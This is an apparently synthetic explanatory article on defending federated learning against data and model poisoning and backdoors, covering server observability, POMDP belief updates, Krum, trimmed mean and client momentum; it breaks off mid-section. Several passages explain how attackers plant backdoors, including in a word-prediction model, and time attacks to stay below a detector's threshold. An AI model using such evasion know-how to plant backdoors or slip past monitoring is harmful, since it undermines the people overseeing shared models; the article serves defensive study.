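# Defending federated learning against poisoning and backdoors when the server only partly observes clients

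## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A coordinating server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photographs people take and the words they type are good training material but also private. According to *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), Google has since used the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and WeBank for rating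 the credit of small firms.

Because clients keep their data private, the server cannot inspect the data behind the updates it combines into its model, and some clients may want the model to fail.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters). Each selected client then runs gradient descent on its own data, often for several passes. For each small batch of examples, it works out which change to each parameter would reduce the model's errors on that batch, then makes the change. The client sends back its update, which is either the changed model or, equivalently, the difference between the changed model and the one the client received. The server averages the updates and the next round begins.

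The rule for averaging, federated averaging or FedAvg, weights each client by the amount of data it holds:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one parameter of the model is currently 1.0. The clients return 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for that parameter, so its new value is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.05. The server does the same for every other parameter, and there may be millions of them.

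If the smallest client returns 10.7 instead of 1.2, the new value is 2.0. That client has only a tenth of the data, but the parameter moves twenty times as far as it did in the honest round, because averaging doesn't limit how far one client can move the result.

A training run gives an attacker many such chances. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues needed 2,000 rounds to reach 85% accuracy, even with a method that reduced the number of rounds. Conventional training took 99,000 steps, each of which would have required a round of communication. An attacker may also have chances after the model is deployed, since clients may go on updating it for as long as it is in use.

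### What attackers do

In data poisoning, a malicious client falsifies its training data, for instance by giving pictures the wrong labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training procedure or with the numbers it sends back. Model poisoning is far more powerful. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on a word-prediction task with some 80,000 participants drawn from Reddit users. To make the planted behaviour appear half the time, an attacker needed 8 participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning alone. Averaging with many honest updates dilutes the effect of poisoned data, but an attacker who controls the update itself can compensate for the dilution.

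Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy or prevent training from converging. A crude version sends the honest update with its sign reversed. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on one chosen part of the task. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of relabelling handwritten 1s as 7s so that the model misreads 1s but few other digits.

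The most important targeted attack is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern of pixels stamped on an image, or something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a word they chose. Zhang and colleagues observe that model poisoning is mostly untargeted and data poisoning is typically targeted, but the strongest backdoor attacks combine false data with a manipulated update.

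A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact for two reasons. First, a large neural network has enough spare capacity to learn an extra rule for a rare kind of input without losing accuracy on other inputs, and the attacker helps preserve that accuracy by mixing correctly labelled images with the backdoored ones during training. Second, the targeted inputs can be so rare that errors on them barely change overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker taking part in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting the main task, so a server that monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack. The backdoor then faded slowly as honest updates overwrote it.

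### Three measures

For this reason, researchers report attack success rate as well as accuracy. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. It can be above zero even when an attack fails. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured 10% for a pixel-pattern attack that failed completely, because its target was "bird" and a tenth of the test images were birds.

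A low attack success rate can also come from a model that has learned little. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) compared four ways of controlling a defence on CIFAR-10. The one with the lowest average attack success rate, 26.9%, left the model 15.9% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The remaining measure, ROC-AUC, evaluates detection. Many defences give each client a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two malicious clients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the malicious client scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ROC-AUC doesn't determine the score above which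 the server should drop a client, and a detector that ranks clients well can still drop honest ones or keep malicious ones if that threshold is badly chosen.

### Honest clients differ too

Poisoned updates are hard to detect because honest updates also differ from one another. Honest updates would look roughly alike if every client held a random sample of the same data, which statisticians call IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data is non-IID. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, so their phones compute different changes to the shared model. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from handwritten digits in which most clients held only two of the ten digits. With the same training settings, a network took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this data, compared with 20 rounds on IID data.

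Most later experiments use an adjustable version of this. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one. The concentration parameter α sets how much the clients differ, from a single class each as α approaches zero to the same mix as the whole population as α grows very large. Without an attacker, plain federated averaging on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, against 86% for training on pooled data.

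Values of α may not be comparable across papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten equally common classes each gets α/10. Giving every class the full α produces much milder skew for the same stated value.

A server that learns from unusual clients has to accept unusual updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated learning is meant to draw on diverse data, including odd and low-quality data, so even an honest client's model may be inaccurate and far from the shared one. To blend in, a malicious update only has to stay within that wide range. Krum is a defence that keeps the update closest to its neighbours. In *FedStrategist* (2025), with 5 malicious clients among 20, it failed completely at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, where honest updates no longer form a tight cluster.

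Skewed data does not fully explain poor detection. When Palit raised α from 0.1 to 5.0, making the clients more similar, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 67.1% and attack success fell, unevenly, from 61.1% to 44.2%. But the malicious clients were no easier to pick out, with ROC-AUC staying between 0.51 and 0.58 throughout.

### Four things the server may not see

"Partial observability" covers several gaps in the server's knowledge, and a defence that handles one may be useless against another.

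In every version of the problem, the server cannot directly observe which clients are honest. Even with a client's full update, it may be unable to tell whether the update came from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. *Fed-Credit* (2024) describes a typical starting point: the server sees local updates but has no training data of its own, no access to the clients' data, and no information about the number of attackers or their strategy. In *TrustFed* (2023), the hidden state is a list that marks each client as honest (0) or malicious (1), and the server learns about it by auditing the models of selected clients. A client's label need not match its behaviour in every round. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies an attacker who poisons only intermittently, so a malicious client's update may be harmless in the round when the server examines it.

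The server also cannot see clients outside the current round. It receives updates only from the clients it samples, which in a large system are a tiny share of the total. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 100 of 83,293 participants took part in each round, so a given client would appear about once in 833 rounds. This leaves the server with almost no history by which to judge a client. *Federated Client Selection under Partial Visibility* (2026) models a server that collects updates and identities from only a subset of clients but has to choose well among all of them.

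The server also cannot see a client's data, including any backdoor trigger in it. If the server has clean images of its own, it can test an update on them and see whether accuracy drops. This test catches crude untargeted attacks much better than it catches backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. To test for a backdoor directly, the server would need inputs that carry the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

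The server's view is most limited when it cannot see individual updates at all, a restriction introduced to protect users' privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that common language models have parameters that change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user recently typed. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates and the total number of examples, so the server can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals those sums and nothing else.

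To see how masking works, suppose client A holds 5, client B holds 8, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A draws a random number, 60, B draws 23, and they exchange these over a private channel. The difference, 60 − 23 = 37, is their mask. A adds it to its value and sends 42. B subtracts it and sends 71 (8 − 37 is −29, which becomes 71 when numbers wrap around at 100). The server adds 42 and 71, gets 113, and keeps 13, which equals 5 + 8 because the masks cancel. Since the mask is random, the server can't learn anything about the 5 from the 42 alone. With more clients, every pair agrees on its own mask, and the clients convert their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range before masking them.

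When a phone loses its connection midway, some masks are left uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues have clients share encrypted fragments of their secrets with one another so that, if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on each value stops the server from exposing it by falsely claiming that the client dropped out. The final sum includes only the clients that finished.

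All of this protects users from a prying server but leaves the model exposed to malicious clients. The security analysis in the 2016 paper assumes that every client follows the protocol honestly. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters it likes because the encryption hides each local model completely. In the three-client example above, the server would see a parameter come out at 2.0 but could not trace the jump to the smallest client. Some designs let the server see slightly more by revealing sums over small groups of clients.

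Most papers on partial observability still give the server signals computed from individual clients' updates. They often use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker acts repeatedly on noisy signals of a hidden state. The signals come from individual updates in the audits in *TrustFed* and for the visible clients in *Federated Client Selection under Partial Visibility*. Palit also relies on individual updates, even though he gives secure aggregation as a main reason why the server sees so little. His algorithm computes three things from each client's update: how closely its direction matches the shared model, how far its size departs from the median, and how it affects accuracy on a validation set. To imitate secure aggregation, he withholds some of these signals, in the strictest case all but the direction. Under real secure aggregation the server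 would not have the direction either, because it is computed from a single client's update.

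## Defence as a decision under partial observability

A server that cannot tell which clients are malicious still has to decide whose updates to use in every round. The decision changes the shared model, and it can also change how much the server learns about its clients. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which comes from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, presented it to artificial intelligence researchers with the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot has to remember what it has seen and done to estimate where it is, and sometimes it does better to read a sign first than to head straight for its goal.

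### The elements of the model

A POMDP has six parts and a discount factor.

| Element | General meaning | For a server facing N clients |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world might be | Which clients are malicious, together with the current shared model |
| Actions | What the decision-maker can do | Include, exclude or down-weight each update; inspect a client |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Clients usually stay as they are; the shared model changes with the updates the server includes |
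| Observations | The signals the decision-maker may receive | For example, "suspicious" or "not suspicious" for each client examined |
| Observation probabilities | The probability of each signal, given the action and the resulting state | How often an attacking client looks suspicious, and how often an honest one does |
| Reward | The immediate payoff of an action in a state | Accuracy, less the harm done by backdoors, the cost of inspections and the loss of honest clients |
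| Discount factor γ | The weight of later rewards, between 0 and 1 | How much the model's future matters compared with this round |

Each client is either honest or malicious, so N clients allow 2^N combinations, which is 32 for five clients and more than a million for twenty. *TrustFed* treats each combination as a separate hypothesis. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state should also include the shared model. A list of malicious clients is not enough, because a backdoor continues to do harm and affect rewards after the server excludes the client that planted it. The server can read every parameter of the model, but the parameters may not reveal whether it contains a backdoor.

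The transition model is simplest if clients never change. *TrustFed* assumes that no client joins or leaves and that a client malicious in the first round stays malicious. If an attacker can take over an honest client halfway through training, the transition model needs to include a small probability that an honest client becomes malicious in each round.

The server's aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over all rounds, with later ones discounted:

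E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

This sum equals the server's expected undiscounted reward if training had a 1 − γ chance of ending after every round. The choice of γ matters for backdoors, whose harm may come long after the attack. Palit uses 0.9 by default in runs of 50 rounds. At that value, a reward 50 rounds away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one, compared with about 61% at 0.99.

### Updating the belief

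The server's belief b assigns a probability to every state. After an action a and a signal o, the server revises it in two steps. It first works out how likely each new state s′ was before the signal arrived, by adding up the ways of getting there:

Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Here T is the transition probability. The server then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying by the probability O that state s′ would produce the observed signal and dividing by the overall probability of that signal, so that the new beliefs add up to one:

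b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

If the model's probabilities are right, the belief contains everything useful in the server's history, so the server should make the same decision after any two sequences of signals that lead to the same belief.

For one client that never changes, the formula becomes much shorter. Let b now stand for the probability that this client is malicious, m for the probability that an attacking client would produce the observed signal, and h for the probability that an honest one would:

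b′ = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·h)

A server could use this formula for each client separately and store N numbers instead of 2^N. Twarakavi and Nadendla simplify similarly by multiplying the clients' individual probabilities to get a joint belief. This simplification is exact only if the clients' types are independent and each signal depends on only one client. An attacker who controls a group of clients breaks the first condition. The second fails for signals such as Palit's comparison of an update's size with the median, since the median depends on every client's update.

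Suppose that a client has a prior probability of 0.2 of being malicious, and that a suspicious signal has probability 0.6 from an attacking client and 0.3 from an honest one. After one suspicious signal, the belief is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

A second suspicious signal raises the probability that the client is malicious to 0.50, and a third raises it to 0.67. Even after three suspicious signals in a row, there is a one in three chance that the client is honest, because the signal is weak and honest clients were four times as common as malicious ones to begin with.

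Odds make the arithmetic easier. Each suspicious signal multiplies the odds that the client is malicious by 0.6/0.3 = 2, so three in a row raise them from 1:4 to 1:2, then 1:1, then 2:1. A signal that is not suspicious multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Taking natural logarithms turns these multiplications into additions of +0.69 and −0.56, and the average amount added per signal measures how fast evidence builds up.

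A client that attacks in every round looks suspicious 60% of the time, so its log-odds change on average by 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 ≈ +0.19 per round. An honest client looks suspicious 30% of the time, and its log-odds change by −0.18 on average. The server can therefore gradually tell the two apart. Raising its belief from 0.2 to 0.95 requires adding 4.33 to the log-odds, which takes about 23 signals from a constant attacker. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where a given client appeared about once in 833 rounds, collecting 23 signals would take about 19,000 rounds.

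If the client instead attacks in half the rounds and trains honestly in the others, it looks suspicious 45% of the time, and the average change is 0.45 × 0.69 − 0.55 × 0.56, or about +0.004. The server's belief about the client still moves up and down with every signal, and a run of suspicious signals may carry it over a threshold by chance, but it has almost no steady drift towards the truth. If the client attacks in fewer than about 49% of rounds, the average change turns negative and the server tends to become more confident that the client is honest.

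Much of the trouble arises because the server compares "attacks in every round" with "never attacks", and this client does neither. If the server instead expected attacks in half the rounds, it would compare 0.45 with 0.3, and its log-odds would rise by about 0.05 per signal on average. The evidence would accumulate, although the server would need about 87 signals to reach 0.95. To set up this comparison, the server would have to know how often the attacker attacks.

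### From belief to action

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. The simplest policy excludes any client whose probability of being malicious, as estimated by the server, exceeds a threshold. Palit instead trains a neural network to raise, lower or hold each client's trust score.

A good policy also accounts for what an action will reveal. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a person facing two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average, so listening is better. Over a long game, the best policy is to keep listening until the person has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required lead grows from two to five.

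The same reasoning applies to a server deciding whether to keep a client. Suppose keeping an honest client for the rest of training is worth 10 points, keeping a malicious one is worth −20, and excluding either is worth 0. If the server believes the client is malicious with probability 0.2, keeping it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The server could first run a check with the same reliability as the signal above. A suspicious result would raise the probability to 0.33, where keeping and excluding are both worth 0. After any other result, keeping would be better. A single check therefore has no value, because no result would make excluding the client better than keeping it.

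With probability 0.144, two checks both come out suspicious and the belief reaches 0.5. Keeping the client would then lose 5 points on average, and excluding it avoids that loss, so the option of running two checks is worth 0.144 × 5 = 0.72 points. If each check carries a penalty of 0.3 points and the server runs the second only after a suspicious first, the expected penalty is 0.41 points. The plan is therefore worth running, but a server that looked only one check ahead would never start it.

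In federated learning, many ordinary decisions have this double effect. Permanently excluding a client protects the model but stops the server from learning more about that client. Including a suspect at low weight lets a little of its update into the model but gives the server more evidence. If the server doesn't sample a client in a round, it learns nothing about that client in that round. The auditing scheme in *TrustFed* values information directly, through a reward that rises as the server becomes more certain and falls as it audits more clients.

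### The cost of an exact solution

The defence problem remains hard to solve when stated as a POMDP. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size, and computer scientists expect no fast general method for it. When the state is fully visible, the time needed grows only polynomially. They also showed that even unlimited computation beforehand would probably not produce an optimal policy that a computer could run efficiently at each step.

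The number of possible defence plans grows quickly even with a single client. Suppose the server can only include or exclude the client, and receives one of two signals after each round. A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of signals. Three rounds require 7 choices, which gives 128 possible plans, and five rounds require 31 choices, which gives more than two billion. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an algorithm can discard many of these plans because they are never the best at any belief. Their algorithm does this faster in practice than earlier ones, but still takes exponential time on some problems.

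The hardness result is about POMDPs in general, and a particular defence problem may have structure that makes it easier. The threshold rule, for instance, takes almost no computation. But with 2^N states and a choice among 2^N subsets of clients, a server is very unlikely to find the best policy by a general method. *TrustFed* cites this hardness as a reason to use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy by trial and error. The resulting policy may be good, but it is not guaranteed to be the best.

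### Where the probabilities and rewards come from

The worked example assumed the figures 0.6 and 0.3. A real server would have to obtain them, but it can't count how often malicious clients look suspicious if it doesn't know which clients are malicious. *TrustFed* assumes that an audit is wrong with a fixed probability q, which is the same for every client and for both false alarms and missed attackers. Palit includes these probabilities in the belief update but doesn't give values for them. A developer could estimate them in a simulation with known attackers, but the estimates would be specific to the simulated attack and client data.

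Assuming a single false-alarm rate for all clients is especially doubtful when their data is non-IID. An honest client with unusual photographs might look suspicious 45% of the time instead of 30%. The server could not distinguish it from the client that attacks in half the rounds, even with more signals of the same kind. An honest client that looks suspicious 60% of the time would appear to be a constant attacker. The belief update makes this worse by treating each round's signal as independent evidence, although the same unusual data may be causing the alarm every time.

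Wrong probabilities also distort the server's estimate of its success. When the state is hidden, the server calculates an action's expected reward from its belief, so it appears, as Kaelbling and colleagues put it, to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They explain that this is harmless if the model is correct, because the belief then matches the true frequencies. If the model is wrong, the server can calculate a high expected reward while a backdoor is at work.

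The server may be unable to calculate the reward. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that rewards and penalties in federated learning depend on evaluation procedures and not directly on the welfare they are meant to serve. For a defence, the closest available measure of that welfare is usually accuracy on clean images, which a backdoor leaves intact. Palit's reward includes the attack success rate and a bonus for penalising the right clients. A simulator can calculate both, but a deployed server would need to know the attacker's trigger and which clients are malicious, which is what it is trying to infer. It could run a policy trained in simulation but could not keep training it with the same reward.

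### When the attacker reacts

A POMDP treats the attacker as part of the environment and describes its behaviour with fixed observation probabilities, which don't fit an attacker that watches the defence and adapts. Suppose the server excludes any client once its belief that the client is malicious reaches 0.5. A malicious client that knows this rule and can estimate the server's belief could attack only when the belief is 0.2 or lower. After a suspicious signal raises the belief to 0.33, the client trains honestly, and the log-odds fall by 0.18 per round on average until the belief is low enough to attack again. A false alarm during this time could still get the client excluded, but an honest client at the same belief runs the same risk.

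The probability of a suspicious signal from this client depends on the server's own belief:

Pr(suspicious | malicious, b) = 0.6 · π(b) + 0.3 · (1 − π(b))

Here π(b) is the probability that the client attacks when the server's belief is b. For the constant attacker, π is always 1, which gives the original 0.6. For the reactive attacker, π is 1 up to a belief of 0.2 and 0 above that, so no single number can replace it. If the server changes its threshold, the attacker changes π, and the probabilities the server estimated under the old threshold are out of date.

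The same dependence appears in network security. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees only intrusion alerts and has to decide when to restore machines that may be compromised. The formula for the defender's belief contains the attacker's strategy, so the defender cannot calculate that belief without assuming how the attacker behaves. Hammar, Li and colleagues assume the attacker sees everything, including the alerts and the defender's past actions, partly because defenders generally don't know what an attacker can see. A malicious client in federated learning may see less, but whenever the server samples that client, it receives the new shared model and can look there for traces of its earlier updates.

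When two decision-makers respond to each other, the problem becomes a partially observable game. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes that the equilibrium of such a security game is generally intractable to compute, and that it depends on unrealistic assumptions that the game never changes and that both players model it correctly. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Its makers had designed it to destroy, but many organisations responded as they would to ordinary ransomware, which extorts money.

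Hammar and colleagues instead have each player keep a set of conjectures about the game and revise the probability of each as evidence comes in. They prove that the conjectures converge to the best fit among those the player considered. If the true behaviour was never in the set, the best fit is still wrong, as it was for the server that considered only constant attackers and honest clients.

Models of federated learning as a game differ in which side moves first and what each side knows. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), the server leads by committing to a defence, and the attacker responds. The server observes the shared model but not which clients are malicious, whereas the attacker knows both. Twarakavi and Nadendla have the attacker act first, and the server then chooses how much weight to give each client. Their attacker also knows which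 clients it controls, while the server does not. Neither side can observe the other's choices, so each holds beliefs about what the other is doing.

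## Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust: robust ways of combining updates

A server can protect the model without working out which clients are malicious. Robust aggregation replaces the average of client updates with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Most such rules store nothing about clients between rounds. Researchers call malicious clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for machines that may send anything. They usually assume the worst case, in which malicious clients work together and see every honest update before choosing their own.

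### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for that parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the n values, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2k)

Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends −10. The mean of the honest values is 1.05, but the plain mean of all five is −1.16. With k = 1, the trimmed mean drops −10 and 1.3 and averages the other three values, which gives 0.97. The median of all five is 1.0.

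If the malicious client sends 0.75 instead of −10, the trimmed mean is still 0.97, so a value that doesn't look odd next to an honest 0.8 does just as much damage. Either value is the only one trimmed at the low end, so the rule cuts an honest high value without cutting an honest low one. This shifts the result by 0.08, and the attacker can repeat the shift in every round and for every parameter.

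Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules and showed that they can work when fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The trimmed mean needs an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance, because k must be at least that large. The median doesn't. With n clients, f of them malicious, and s training examples per client, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

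(f/n) / √s + 1 / √(s·n)

This holds even for strongly convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The first term comes from the attackers and depends on their share, so recruiting more clients doesn't reduce it if a tenth of the newcomers are malicious too. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from limited data, and it shrinks as more clients join. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, but the median has an extra error of order 1/s, which matters when each client holds little data.

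Both results assume that all clients draw data from the same distribution and that extreme gradients are rare, though the trimmed mean needs a stricter limit on extreme gradients. Yin and colleagues also tested the rules on handwritten digits, with 2 of 40 machines training on false labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

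Small errors in separate parameters add up in a large model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, without the condition on extreme gradients, both rules' error can exceed the best achievable by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, √d is 1,000.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed, compares whole updates. The server gives each update Vᵢ a score by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

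s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

Krum then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The score must include only distances to near neighbours. If it included every distance, some attackers could send extreme updates to pull the centre of the group far away, and an accomplice could send an update at that centre and have it selected.

In the example above, n is 5 and f is 1, so each value's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. When the malicious value is −10, it scores about 238, and the honest values 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.05. When the malicious value is 0.75, it is close enough to the honest 0.8 to lower that value's score from 0.13 to 0.04, so Krum selects 0.8. Although this update came from an honest client, it is 0.25 below the honest mean, three times the error of the trimmed mean.

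An attacker can also get Krum to select its own update. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a malicious client in a group of ten trained its update to serve the attack while performing well on ordinary data. Krum selected its update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack succeeded, and the final model still performed well on ordinary inputs.

Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates at most 8 attackers in a group of 20 clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that a small change to the rule extends the guarantee to any number of attackers below half. No rule that only compares clients with one another can tolerate more, because the server cannot tell which of two equal and opposing groups is honest.

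The guarantee also assumes IID data and little noise. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than about 9% of that gradient's length. Clients can reduce the noise by using larger batches. But the condition becomes harder to meet as training progresses, because the gradient shrinks near the optimum and the noise may not.

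Selecting one update also wastes the work of all the other honest clients, so Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, is more popular.

### The error floor under non-IID data

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure robustness with a single number, the worst case of this ratio:

κ* = max ‖F − x̄‖² / (mean squared distance of the honest updates from x̄)

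Here F is the rule's output and x̄ is the mean of the honest updates. A lower κ* means a more robust rule, but no rule has a κ* below f/(n − 2f).

A small case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose the server knows that 5 of 20 clients are malicious, and for one parameter 15 clients send 0 and 5 send 1. If the five are the attackers, all the honest clients sent 0, so a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers may be among the fifteen. The honest clients are then ten who sent 0 and five who sent 1, with a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. Returning 0 ignores those five honest clients with unusual data and gives a squared error of 1/9. This is half the variance, and f/(n − 2f) is also 5/10 = 1/2.

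The floor is therefore proportional to how much honest updates differ. With IID data, the differences are random noise, which clients can average away over more examples or rounds. With non-IID data, some of the difference remains however much they average, so the floor remains too.

For the same 5 attackers among 20, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds Krum's κ* between 0.5 and 9. Bareilles and colleagues narrowed the range to between 1.5 and 8.7, although researchers had regarded the earlier analysis as tight. They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. When Multi-Krum averages the 15 best-scoring updates, its κ* is between 2.0 and 5.8. This range overlaps Krum's, so the theory does not yet show that Multi-Krum is better in this case, though Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it was.

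One remedy for differences in clients' data is bucketing, in which the server averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, explain that this makes the inputs to the rule more alike. It also spreads the attackers' influence, since one malicious client contaminates its whole group. If twenty clients, five of them malicious, are paired at random, the attackers could contaminate five of the ten groups.

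Robust rules can ignore unusual data even when no client attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a digit classifier on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. Every client was honest and drew data from the same mix. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, which was those classes' share of the data. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

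### Small attacks over many rounds

The malicious 0.75 in the earlier example is a simple version of a published attack called "A Little Is Enough". As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then all send a value slightly to one side of the mean. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, their formula gives a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. About 8 of the 20 honest values would normally lie further out on that side. With the 5 malicious values, they make a majority of 13, so the median lands on the attackers' value.

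One such shift does little harm, but repeated shifts in the same direction accumulate. As the model moves away from the optimum, the honest gradients pulling it back grow until they cancel the attack. If the attackers add a bias b to the gradient and the loss has curvature μ, the model settles at a distance b/μ from the optimum, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its minimum. The same bias therefore does more damage when the loss is flatter.

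Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. Consider any rule that would give the same result if the server shuffled the clients' names in every round. For such a rule, with enough clients, there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at least of the order of

δσ² / μ

where δ is the malicious share of clients and σ² is the variance of honest gradients. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fall into this class because they use only the current round's updates. Running more rounds cannot remove the error, since a rule that doesn't track clients cannot notice that the same ones always err in the same direction.

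Their remedy is client momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

With β = 0.9, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random errors in different rounds partly cancel, which reduces the variance of honest updates to about a tenth, but a constant malicious bias remains. In the example, the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.18, so 0.75 is less than two standard deviations below their mean. If the differences between honest values are random from round to round, momentum reduces that standard deviation to about 0.06. The value 0.75 is then five standard deviations away, so the attacker has to make its bias much smaller to stay hidden.

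With a suitable robust rule, momentum makes the remaining error shrink towards zero as training continues. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, it generally improved every rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, especially against the small coordinated attacks. However, the theory assumes IID data. When an honest client has unusual data, momentum preserves the lasting difference in its updates just as it preserves an attacker's bias.

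The theory also requires the same clients to be malicious throughout. If different clients could turn malicious each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. The server must therefore stop attackers from returning under new identities, for instance by registering all participants.

### Norm clipping

The rule that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend with momentum is a form of norm clipping. In ordinary norm clipping, the server shortens any update longer than a limit τ to exactly that length. If honest updates never exceed the limit, they pass unchanged, and attackers who make up a share δ of the clients can contribute at most δτ to the average. Centred clipping instead measures each update xᵢ from the previous round's result v:

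v′ = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

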